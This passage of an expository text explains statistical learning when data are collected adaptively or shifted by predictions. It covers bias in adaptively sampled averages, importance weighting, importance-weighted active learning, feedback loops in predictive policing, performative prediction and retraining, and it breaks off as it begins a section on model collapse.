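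A system can also choose which population to sample. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study a learner that needs one rule to work well on k different distributions, such as the mail of k companies. When a perfect rule exists, a learner that decides in advance how much to sample from each distribution needs order dk/ε examples, while one that adapts needs order (d + k)/ε. With d = k = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 10,000/ε and 200/ε. With only three rounds of sampling, the learner needs about 1,100/ε. Adaptivity does less harm here than in the four-group example because the learner chooses only the distribution, and the examples it then receives are a fresh random sample from that distribution.

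### Averages that are too low or too high

Selection can bias an estimate as simple as an average. Take a source that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone draws from it once, and draws again only if the first result is 1. Half the time the record is a single 0. A quarter of the time it is 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, and a quarter of the time it is 1 and 1. The expected average is therefore

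0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375,

although the source's true mean is 0.5. An unlucky first draw stands uncorrected, while a lucky one gets diluted by a second draw.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that sample averages are biased downward under two general conditions. Their result covers procedures that choose one of several options to sample in each round, such as a clinical trial that gives more patients the treatment that looks better so far. *Exploit* means that if the procedure would sample an option, it would also do so if that option had the same number of results but a higher average. *Independence of irrelevant options* means that when the procedure does not pick an option, that option's results do not influence which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected average of every option after a fixed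 number of rounds is at most its true mean. The two are equal only if an option's results do not affect how often the procedure samples it. With two options, Exploit alone is enough.

Common algorithms meet both conditions, including greedy selection, which always samples the option with the highest average so far. Suppose a greedy procedure samples two fair 0/1 sources once each, then takes a third draw from the one that did better, or from a source chosen in advance if they tie. Each source's expected average is then 0.4375, below its true mean of 0.5, even for the source that gets the extra draw in a tie.

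Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, reply that this result could mislead practitioners, because it covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. Their analysis includes a formula that makes the sign of the bias easy to see. Let X̄ be an option's average, N its number of draws and μ its true mean. Each draw has expectation μ given the past, so the expected total of the draws is μ·E[N]. The total is also X̄·N, and it follows that

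E[X̄] − μ = −Cov(X̄, N) / E[N].

In the example that gave 0.375, the covariance is 0.1875 and E[N] is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. The bias is negative because samples with more draws tend to have higher averages. A researcher who stops as soon as the results look good creates the opposite pattern, where samples with fewer draws tend to have higher averages. If someone draws from the fair source until the first 1 appears, the average is 1/N, and its expectation is ln 2, or about 0.69.

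Choosing which option to report can also raise the average. If someone draws once from each of two fair sources and reports the higher result, the expected report is 0.75. Shin and colleagues call stopping "optimistic" when higher results make the experiment end sooner, and choosing "optimistic" when higher results from an option make it more likely to be reported. They prove that each produces a positive bias when the rest of the procedure does not depend on the data.

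When a procedure combines these effects, they can bias its averages in opposite directions. The algorithm lil'UCB searches for the best option by sampling whichever one has the highest average plus an allowance for uncertainty. It stops once it has sampled one option many more times than all the others combined, and reports that option. Nie and colleagues show that its averages are too low in expectation at any fixed time, while Shin and colleagues prove that the average of the option it reports when it stops is too high. A company that uses lil'UCB to test products should therefore expect the winner to do somewhat worse after launch than in the test.

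### Importance weighting

A system that knows how likely it was to select each example can correct for the selection. Let Q be the distribution that produced the examples and P the distribution of interest. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on an example x by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The weighted loss then has the right expectation:

E_Q[w(x)·L(x)] = Σ Q(x)·(P(x)/Q(x))·L(x) = Σ P(x)·L(x) = E_P[L(x)].

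If a learner receives inputs from P and requests the label of input x with probability p(x), the weight for each labeled example is 1/p(x). Unlabeled examples count zero, so the expected contribution of an example with loss L(x) is p(x) × (1/p(x)) × L(x) = L(x). This holds even if p depends on the whole history, because the calculation averages only over the current decision. Weighted conformal methods rely on the same identity.

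Suppose a second draw from the fair source always follows a 1 and follows a 0 with probability 0.1. The unweighted average now has expectation 0.3875. The weighted estimate gives the second result a weight of 1 after a 1 and 10 after a 0, counts it as zero if there was no second draw, adds it to the first result, and divides the total by two. The weighted second result contributes 0.5 on average after a 1 and 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 after a 0. The first result also averages 0.5, so the estimate has expectation (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

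Weighting removes the bias but increases the variance. One time in forty, the record is a 0 followed by a rare second draw that comes out 1, and the weighted estimate is then (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The variance of the weighted estimate is 0.6875, compared with about 0.169 for the unweighted average and 0.125 for two ordinary draws. If someone repeats the experiment n times and averages the estimates, the variance of either method shrinks as 1/n, but the unweighted average keeps its bias of 0.1125. The two methods have the same mean squared error at n = 41, and weighting has the smaller error for larger n. In this case, using only the first draw of each pair would be better than weighting, because it is also unbiased and has a variance of 0.25.

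Practitioners often accept some bias to avoid such extreme weights. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two ways to do this. One raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other uses the weight P/((1 − λ)Q + λP), which cannot exceed 1/λ, so with λ = 0.2 no weight exceeds 5.

### When a label has no chance of appearing

The derivation divides by Q(x), so it requires *overlap*, meaning that Q must give positive probability to every input that matters under P. The estimate gets noisier as p(x) gets smaller. If p(x) is zero, no example of that kind enters the sample, so weighting cannot recover the missing information.

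Data have *selective labels* when a decision determines whether an outcome is observed. Suppose a bank rejects 30% of applicants on the basis of recorded features and has never lent to anyone like them. If 90% of accepted applicants repay, the repayment rate among all applicants could be anything from 63%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 93%, if all of them would have. Making more loans to the kind of applicants it already accepts will not narrow this range. The bank can narrow it only by lending to some of the applicants it now rejects, or by assuming that a pattern among accepted applicants also holds for rejected ones.

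Overlap in the recorded features is still not enough if the decision also used something unrecorded. Kimura and Hino report a theorem of Zadrozny's that weighting by recorded features is valid if, given those features, selection does not depend on the label. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants whose files are identical. Half make a good impression, and 95% of them would repay. The other half make a poor impression, and 75% of them would repay. The officer accepts everyone in the first half and a fifth of the second. Of all the applicants, 85% would repay, but about 92% of those accepted would. Because the files are identical, any weights based on them are equal and leave the 92% unchanged. If the bank had recorded the impressions, it could have given accepted applicants a weight of 1 if they made a good impression and 5 if they made a poor one, and recovered the 85%.

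### Importance weighted active learning

A learner that selects labels by tossing its own coin has a great advantage over the bank, because it knows the selection probabilities exactly. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use this in an algorithm known as IWAL. For each message xₜ that arrives, the algorithm:

1. computes a probability pₜ from the message and the history;
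2. requests the label with probability pₜ;
3. stores the message with weight 1/pₜ if it did request the label;
4. picks the rule with the lowest weighted loss so far.

If pₜ never falls below some p_min > 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted loss of every rule in a finite class H, averaged over all T messages, is within

(√2 / p_min) · √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true risk. The proof uses the martingale argument for dependent data, with terms as large as 1/p_min, and then the union bound. The messages themselves must still be i.i.d. For 1,000 rules, a tolerance of 0.05, 95% confidence and p_min = 0.1, the bound asks for about 848,000 messages. Even if the learner labels only a tenth of them, that is 40 times the 2,120 labels that suffice with random sampling. So this theorem guarantees that IWAL eventually finds the best rule, but it does not promise a saving.

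A particular choice of pₜ gives a better guarantee. This version keeps a set of rules whose weighted loss is close to the lowest, and sets pₜ to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the current message, for any possible label. With 0–1 loss, pₜ is 1 if the remaining rules disagree and 0 if they agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best rule stays in the set throughout, and after T messages the selected rule's risk exceeds the best by at most 2Δ, where

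Δ = √( (8/(T − 1)) · ln(2T(T − 1)·|H|²/δ) ).

This holds without any p_min, even though overlap seems necessary, because the algorithm only has to compare rules. When pₜ is zero, all the remaining rules have the same loss on that message, so the missing label could not change their order. When pₜ is positive, the losses of any two remaining rules differ by at most pₜ, so dividing the difference by pₜ cannot produce a large term. The missing labels would still matter for estimating the selected rule's actual error rate.

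The constants are again conservative. This bound needs about 131,000 messages, though not all of their labels, to guarantee that the selected rule is within 0.10 of the best of a thousand. Beygelzimer and colleagues got more encouraging results in their experiments. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, IWAL performed about as well as a learner with all the labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler version based on decision trees had an error rate of 9.0% on a spam dataset with 44.2% of the labels, against 8.9% with all of them. On a dataset of handwritten letters, its error rate was 13.8% with 75% of the labels, against 13.0% with all of them.

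Weighting also does not make the chosen sample as informative as a random one for every purpose. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, point out that the weights restore the right proportions but cannot add detail where the learner took few examples. If a company uses a simple filter to choose which examples to label and later trains a different model on them, the new model may need more examples from the region where the filter chose few. They argue that no active learning strategy can avoid this problem for all later models. In one of their constructed datasets, single outliers with large weights often distorted the second model, although they found this effect hard to produce on purpose.

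### Predictive policing

Selective labels can reinforce themselves when a system uses the number of recorded cases to decide where to look next. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and officers then record crimes in the places they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study this feedback in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn model, a standard way to describe processes in which past outcomes affect the chances of later ones.

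The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for region A and black for region B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the region of that colour, and puts the ball back. The officer discovers a crime with probability equal to the region's true crime rate. If that happens, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

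If the two regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the initial numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, the researchers' counts of past incidents in two Oakland neighbourhoods, the share would settle near 62%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Patrols would therefore preserve the old imbalance permanently, even though the crime rates were equal.

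If the crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols going to the region with more crime tends to 100% with probability 1. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B gains balls 10% faster on average than A, relative to the number each already has. But the share can take extremely long to approach 100%. Ignoring chance, the number of B's balls grows as the number of A's balls to the power 1.1. Starting from one ball each, B would reach 90% of patrols only after A had accumulated 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, balls. For rates this close, luck in the first few days affects the split of patrols far more than the runaway effect does.

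The effect appeared much faster in simulations based on Oakland data. Estimated drug use produced 3.69 incidents a day in one neighbourhood and 2.82 in the other. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, which speeds up the process because new records then make up more of the total. Within 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier neighbourhood, though it should have received only 56.7% of them.

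Residents' crime reports do not depend on patrols, so they weaken the feedback. In the model without forgetting, the busier neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols is about 60% if reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, about 78% if discovered incidents have nine-tenths of the weight, and 100% if only discovered incidents count.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents. If the system sends the officer to A with probability q, it keeps an incident from A with probability 1 − q and one from B with probability q. The expected additions are then q(1 − q) times A's crime rate and (1 − q)q times B's, so they are proportional to the crime rates. This corrects for patrol frequency, as weighting each incident by the inverse of the patrol probability would, but it wastes data. If the crime rates are equal and q is 0.9, the filter discards 82% of the incidents.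 At q = 1 it keeps nothing, because without patrols in B there is no overlap.

The filter changes only the inputs, so a police department could apply it without altering the software. In simulations with the model behind PredPol, a commercial product, the filtered predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. The runaway also depends on a flaw in the urn, which records crimes but not visits. A system that divided the crimes it found by the number of visits would estimate the rates of 10% and 11% directly, with at most a mild bias from adaptive sampling.

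Neither remedy corrects for differences in what officers record. If officers in one neighbourhood record offences that they would ignore in another, correcting for the number of patrols leaves that difference in the data. Ensign and colleagues assume that discovered and reported incidents both reflect the true crime rate. They acknowledge that crime reporting is uneven and that their solution might not work without this assumption.

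### Confidence intervals after adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling can also make the usual confidence interval for an average unreliable. The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result and N is the number of results. This interval relies on the average being approximately normally distributed, which adaptive sampling can prevent even when N is large.

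Bayesian analysis seems to avoid the difficulty because its calculation is exactly the one for i.i.d. data. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the possible true means, and updates it to a *posterior* using the probability of the data under each mean. The system's choices depend only on the history, so their probabilities are the same for every candidate mean and cancel out. The result still depends on the prior. For i.i.d. data, the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* shows that, under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the usual estimate as the sample grows, whatever the prior.

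*Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) extends the theorem to adaptive sampling. When a system chooses among finitely many options whose results are normally distributed with known variance, the theorem holds if the number of draws from every option grows without limit and the prior has a continuous, bounded density that is positive at the true means. In a more general setting, the system chooses a vector of features and observes a linear function of it plus normal noise. The information about the least explored combination of features must then grow without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the information about the most explored one. Many efficient algorithms sample inferior options only about ln n times in n rounds, which is enough for the finite-option result but too few for this stricter condition.

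Under the theorem, the Bayesian interval and the usual one agree in the limit, but both can still be wrong. Earlier work requires *stability* to guarantee that they cover a given true mean 95% of the time, meaning that the amount of information about each option follows a path predictable in advance. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best, can violate this condition. If it runs in batches and two options have exactly the same mean, the split of draws between them remains random, the averages do not become normally distributed, and the interval does not have its stated coverage.

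This does not contradict the Bayesian guarantee, which averages over possible means according to the prior. A continuous prior gives probability zero to two means being exactly equal. But a company that tests two nearly identical products is close to that case and may care about coverage there. Intervals based on martingale concentration can remain valid without normality, but they are wider. Du and colleagues also warn that the prior's influence may fade only logarithmically for the most efficient algorithms, because they sample inferior options so rarely.

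## What happens when predictions change the people they are about?

A system's predictions can change the labels themselves, as well as which labels it sees. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a theory of predictions that alter what they predict.

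The theory replaces the single distribution D with a *distribution map*, which gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of examples that arises when that model is in use. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the distribution that it produces. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk when all models are compared on D(θ), the distribution that θ produces.

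*Repeated risk minimisation* is an idealised form of retraining. The lender deploys a model, observes the resulting distribution, switches to the model with the lowest risk on that distribution, and repeats. A model is stable if this procedure leaves it unchanged.

The map assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. This assumption fails for borrowers who are still paying off an expensive loan from last year. Later *stateful* versions of the theory let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model.

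### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from optimality using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is −1 or 1 with equal chance. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. μ is the pattern that exists without any model, and ε is the strength of the feedback rather than a tolerance. The loss is the squared difference between outcome and prediction.

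Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. A model with θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone, and the outcome is then 1 for 60% of people with X = 1 and 40% of those with X = −1. Squared loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, so each retraining replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.3θ. Starting from zero, θ becomes 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139. It approaches the solution of θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which is 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.143.

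To find the optimum, split the expected loss into the variance of the outcome, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², and the squared error of the predicted probability, (μ + εθ − θ)². Their sum is

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Outcome probability when X = 1 | Risk in use | Risk on the original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit before feedback | 0.1 | 63% | 0.2340 | 0.2400 |
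| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 0.2418 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 67.5% | 0.2250 | 0.2625 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model predicts 75% where the true figure is 67.5%, which adds 0.0056 to its loss. It still has a lower total loss because its more extreme predictions push the true probabilities further from 50%, which makes outcomes more predictable and lowers their variance from 0.2296 to 0.2194.

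The last column gives each model's risk on the people as they were under θ = 0. Retraining slightly raises this risk, because the stable model fits a pattern that it partly caused. The optimal model does worse on this population than a constant prediction of 50%, which has a risk of 0.25.

### When retraining settles

Retraining cannot settle unless similar models lead to similar data. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data with the *Wasserstein-1* distance, also called the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every applicant reports one krone more income, the Wasserstein-1 distance is one krone, although the total variation distance can be as large as 1. The map from θ to D(θ) is ε-*sensitive* if the Wasserstein-1 distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is always at most ε times the distance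 between θ and θ′.

Their theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is *smooth*, so that its slope in θ changes by at most β when θ or the example moves by one unit.
- The loss is *strongly convex*, so that its slope in θ rises by at least γ for each unit of θ.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

Retraining then converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

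The argument is easiest to follow when θ is a single number. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ has been in use. At G(θ), the average slope of the loss on D(θ) is zero. Switching to the data from another model θ′ moves the examples by at most ε|θ − θ′| on average, so by smoothness the slope at that point changes by at most βε|θ − θ′|. Strong convexity makes the slope rise by at least γ per unit, so a new point of zero slope lies no more than βε|θ − θ′|/γ away. That point is G(θ′), and therefore

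|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ)·|θ − θ′|.

When the factor is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.3, the same rate at which θ approached 0.143.

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each missing condition. Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. The best θ is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative, so retraining alternates between the two extremes for any ε above zero. Retraining can also oscillate when the loss is strongly convex but has a kink. In one example with ε = 0.1, it alternates between 2 and −5 forever.

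If the feedback is too strong, retraining can fail to converge even with a well-behaved loss. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction, this happens once ε reaches 1. At ε = 1.5, retraining from zero gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and the predictions keep growing. At ε = 1, no stable model exists. There can also be no stable model when people respond abruptly to a small change in the prediction. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and otherwise jam it. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0% and 100%. Under squared loss the optimal prediction is 50%, even though the road is always clear when the app predicts that.

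*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rate in the theorem is the best possible for retraining on the latest data alone, by constructing a problem that attains it. It also shows that averaging the last two datasets raises the permitted strength of feedback by about 15%, under a different measure of sensitivity and for distributions that stay close to a common base.

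Suppose drivers avoid roads where an app predicts jams, so that a prediction θ leads to congestion of 1 − 1.2θ. Each retraining overshoots the stable prediction of about 0.455, and the distance from it grows by 20% every time. Training on the last two rounds together averages an overshoot with the undershoot before it, and the predictions converge. Averaging would not help if congestion were 1 + 1.2θ, because every error would then have the same sign.

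With finite data, the lender draws a fresh sample in each round. Given the model in use, these examples are still i.i.d. draws from D(θ), so guarantees for independent samples apply within the round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the sensitivity is below γ/(2β), then with high probability retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there. The required sample can be very large, because halving the radius of the neighbourhood multiplies the sample size by about 2^m, where m is the number of values in each example. With ten features and one outcome, the factor is about 2,048.

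Retraining often converges even when the sufficient conditions for convergence are not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with real records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features to improve their scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the feedback was weak and failed to converge when it was strong. A variant that takes one small gradient step per round also converged under weak feedback, although none of the tested settings met the theorem's condition for it. The researchers chose the rule for how people responded, so the simulation does not show how strongly actual applicants react.

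### What a stable model promises

Predictions are stable when they match the outcomes that result from using them. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.85 points because the lender charges more interest. The default rate is then 0.1 + 0.85r for a prediction r. The first model predicts 10%, and 18.5% of borrowers default. A model retrained on that outcome predicts 18.5%, and 25.7% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both converge to two-thirds.

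An auditor who compared these predictions with the outcomes would find no error. But nine in ten of the same borrowers would have repaid at the lowest rate. The stable model accurately predicts outcomes in a situation that the lender's prices created, so its accuracy is not evidence that the prices were reasonable.

The performative optimum can be worse for the borrowers. Under squared loss the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.65r − 0.7r². It is 0.10 for a prediction of 0%, 0.22 for the stable prediction and 0.05 for a prediction of 100%. The optimum therefore predicts that everyone will default, and 95% of them do. Performative risk counts only the predictability of outcomes, so a lender that cares about repayment needs a different objective. (Whether training gives a learner an incentive to steer outcomes in this way is a separate question.)

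Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes as an example moves. This bound is small when feedback is weak. For the lender it is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out very little. The true distance is 0.33, and the stable model's risk is more than four times the optimum's.

This lender meets all three conditions for convergence, yet its performative risk curves downward, with low points at r = 0% and r = 100%. A search that reduces the risk by changing r in small steps could stop at 0% and miss the lower risk at 100%. Perdomo and colleagues point out that minimising performative risk is therefore harder in general than finding a stable model.

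### When the sample and the population react

Organisations often try a model on a small group before using it everywhere. The trial group and, later, the wider population may both react to the predictions, and their reactions may differ. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., ICML 2026) studies what can be learned from a sample under these conditions. One of its examples is a navigation app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

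Classical learning theory covers the case where releasing a model changes neither the training sample nor the population the model is used on. If the release changes only the sample, the question is how well a model retrained on the altered data works for the unaltered population. If it changes only the population, the training data are sound but describe people as they were before the release. If it changes both, the model learns from one changed distribution and is then used on another.

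The bounds need a strongly convex and smooth loss, a limit on the sensitivity of the data to the model and to their own previous state, and an initial sample of n i.i.d. examples. They do not need to know how people respond. Let m be the largest number of people in the sample whose data change in any one round, and let T be the number of times the company fits the model. When only the sample reacts, the final model's excess risk on the original population is at most the sum of two terms that shrink as n grows and a *performative term* proportional to

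(q^(T−1) − 1)/(q − 1) · (m/n)^(1/p).

Here p ≥ 1 depends on the version of the Wasserstein distance. The number q combines the sensitivity of the data with how much the fitted model can change when its data change. The first factor never exceeds 2 if q = 0.5, equals T − 1 if q = 1, and is about 113 after ten retrainings if q = 1.5.

A larger sample does not remove the performative term unless the share of people who change, m/n, also shrinks to zero. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The trade-off applies to guarantees made without knowing how people will respond. In the coin example, where the response is simple and consistent, retraining on changed data reduces the model's error on its own distribution to zero.

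When the population reacts too, the worst case is that people in the sample make the predictions come true while people outside it make them fail. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% before anyone reacts, and 3% of each group then change their outcomes. If all the changes in the sample turn errors into correct predictions, the company sees an error rate of 17%. If all the changes in the population turn correct predictions into errors, the true rate is 23%. The gap is twice the share of people who react, and the general bound contains the term 2LR for the same reason, where R limits the shift in either group. The bound's other terms shrink as n grows. This version also requires that the models' predictions do not change abruptly with the inputs.

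The company has to estimate how many people outside the sample will react. Rodemann and colleagues estimate the population's share from the share of the sample that reacted, m/n, and add a margin for sampling error. This works if the sample is drawn at random from the population. Drivers in San Francisco are not a random sample of Bay Area drivers, so a company that tests only there has no guarantee that drivers elsewhere will react at the same rate.

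They advise deploying the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later rounds to estimate the response rate. The first model has the tightest bound because each retraining adds to the worst-case shift. Pooling data from the rounds can also narrow the margin. But the pooled formula counts five rounds with the same 1,000 people as 5,000 independent observations, which makes the margin too narrow if the same people respond each time. The model with the tightest bound also may not be the best one. In the coin example, the first model has a risk in use of 0.234, and retraining lowers it to 0.2296.

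### German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Job centres in many countries predict which newly unemployed people will stay unemployed and offer training to those at high risk. If the training helps them find work, the prediction turns out to be wrong.

The data are a 2% sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, with more than 60 million rows in raw form. The model is a logistic regression with 28 features covering employment history, education, skills and demographics. The first calculation covers 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or about 3%. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's expected loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the training data by at most about 0.30. Sampling contributes 0.01 of this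 bound, and the performative term contributes 0.29.

The loss here is log loss, so a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. A possible gap of 0.30 is large on that scale, even though the data changed for only 3% of people. The calculation also treats every change as a response to predictions, although some people's data would have changed within two weeks anyway. Records of the predictions job centres made at the time are usually unavailable. Rodemann and colleagues therefore call the exercise an illustration rather than an application.

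The second calculation simulates the response. It takes 41,585 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and assigns those with the highest predicted risk to training, varying the share from 1% to 50%. The simulation assumes that training always works, so it changes every participant's outcome from unemployed to employed. The same policy then applies to the whole country. As the share in training grows, so does the bound on the gap between the model's loss on the sample and its loss on the population.

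Rodemann and colleagues conclude that predictions become less reliable as more people receive training. Their calculation shows only that the guarantee weakens, because an upper bound on the error can rise while the error itself does not. A job centre that offers training also should not want its predictions of long-term unemployment to come true. If the training helped everyone the model flagged find work, all those predictions would be wrong and the programme would be a complete success.

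### Shifts with two causes

A lender's data also change for reasons unrelated to its model, such as a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of shift by writing the distribution in round t as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ,

where Pₜ does not depend on the model and αₜ is its share of the data. This mixture weakens the feedback: each retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ, so retraining can work at sensitivities that would otherwise be too high.

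Suppose half of the lender's borrowers pay a fixed rate whatever the model predicts, and 10% of that half default. The default rate across all borrowers is then 0.1 + 0.425r, and the stable prediction falls from 66.7% to 17.4%. The performative risk now curves upward and is lowest at a prediction of 0%, so the lender can no longer minimize it by driving almost everyone into default.

But the stable model now moves whenever Pₜ does. If a recession raises the default rate in the fixed-rate group from 10% to 30%, the stable prediction rises from 17.4% to 34.8%, and one retraining closes 57.5% of the distance to it. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure regret against the stable model of each round instead of against one fixed model. If κ < 1 is the largest factor by which a retraining multiplies the distance, and L limits how fast the performative risk changes with θ, the regret of retraining is at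 most

L/(1 − κ) · (initial distance + total movement of the stable model).

A single recession adds a fixed amount to this bound, so the regret per round still shrinks to zero. If conditions change erratically every month, retraining always fits the model to the previous month's conditions. The total movement grows in proportion to time, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

Lee and Zrnic used credit records of 30,000 people to simulate borrowers who adjust some of their features in response to a model. They mixed in a second group that did not respond. When the second group changed at random in each round, retraining had less regret if that group's share shrank quickly. When the group stayed the same, retraining had less regret if its share remained large, because a fixed group gives the model a steady target.

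Following the optimum requires experiments, because data from one model do not show how people would respond to another. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that deploys two slightly different models at once, for instance on two halves of the population, and moves θ towards the one with the lower risk. If the performative risk is convex, the regret against each round's optimum is of order d√T·(1 + total movement of the optimum), where d is the number of adjustable values in the model. When the learner can try only one model at a time and sees one example from it, √T becomes T^(3/4).

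### What survives strong feedback

These convergence results require feedback that is weak, or that other influences dilute. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining preserves when the model's influence is larger than everything else. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. The expected watch time of video x is

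s(x) + b·f(x),

where f(x) is the prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is the *stable signal*, the part that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality.

When b exceeds 1, plain retraining usually diverges, but a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. If the platform adds δ·f(x)² to the squared loss, each retraining replaces f with (s + b·f)/(1 + δ). Repeated retraining then converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever 1 + δ > |b|. In ordinary learning such a penalty helps a model generalise from a small sample, but here its purpose is to weaken the feedback.

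Suppose three videos have stable signals of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 minutes, with b = 2 and δ = 4. The first model predicts 0, 0 and 3 minutes, badly overrating the last video. After four retrainings, the predictions are about 0.32, 0.19 and 0.14 minutes, which puts the videos in the right order. With further retraining, the predictions approach 0.33, 0.2 and 0.07 minutes, but the actual watch times approach 1.67, 1 and 0.33 minutes, five times the predictions.

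The platform can correct the values if it knows b, and Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to find it. In the coin example, retraining without a penalty took θ from 0 to 0.1 to 0.13. The second step is 0.3 times the first, so the feedback strength is 0.3, and the stable signal is 0.1. The platform can then calculate the stable model, 0.1/0.7, without further retraining. With finite samples, noise in the fitted models would make the ratio of the steps less accurate, especially once the steps become small.

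If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Retraining then converges to the direction of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. Strong feedback slows convergence. If the model's influence is nine times the signal's, each round reduces the error by at least 10%, so 22 rounds are enough to cut it tenfold. The error here is the tangent of half the angle between prediction and signal. Hardt applies related reasoning to language models that train partly on their own text.

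The ranking result depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. If its strength varies, the limit with a penalty is s(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)), and videos that respond more to prominence gain an advantage. With δ = 4, a video with a signal of 1.0 and no feedback gets a prediction of 0.2, while one with a signal of 0.6 and feedback of 3 gets 0.3 and ranks above it. Under Hardt's formulas, which cover this case, retraining still converges, but no longer to the ranking by quality.

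The theorem also assumes that every kind of example keeps appearing in the data. Predictive policing can violate this assumption because officers discover no incidents in neighbourhoods they don't patrol. A stable signal is any part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, desirable or not. Differences between neighbourhoods in what officers choose to record are therefore stable signals too, and retraining preserves them.

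## What happens when a model is trained on its own output?

A model can also change its data without anyone reacting to it, when the text or images it generates enter its successor's training set. Researchers call the resulting deterioration *model collapse*, though they disagree about how much deterioration the term requires. The basic mechanism appears even in a model with only two parameters.

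### A Gaussian that learns from itself

Suppose we draw 100 independent points from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ² and fit a normal distribution to them by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from that average. We then draw 100 new points from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat.

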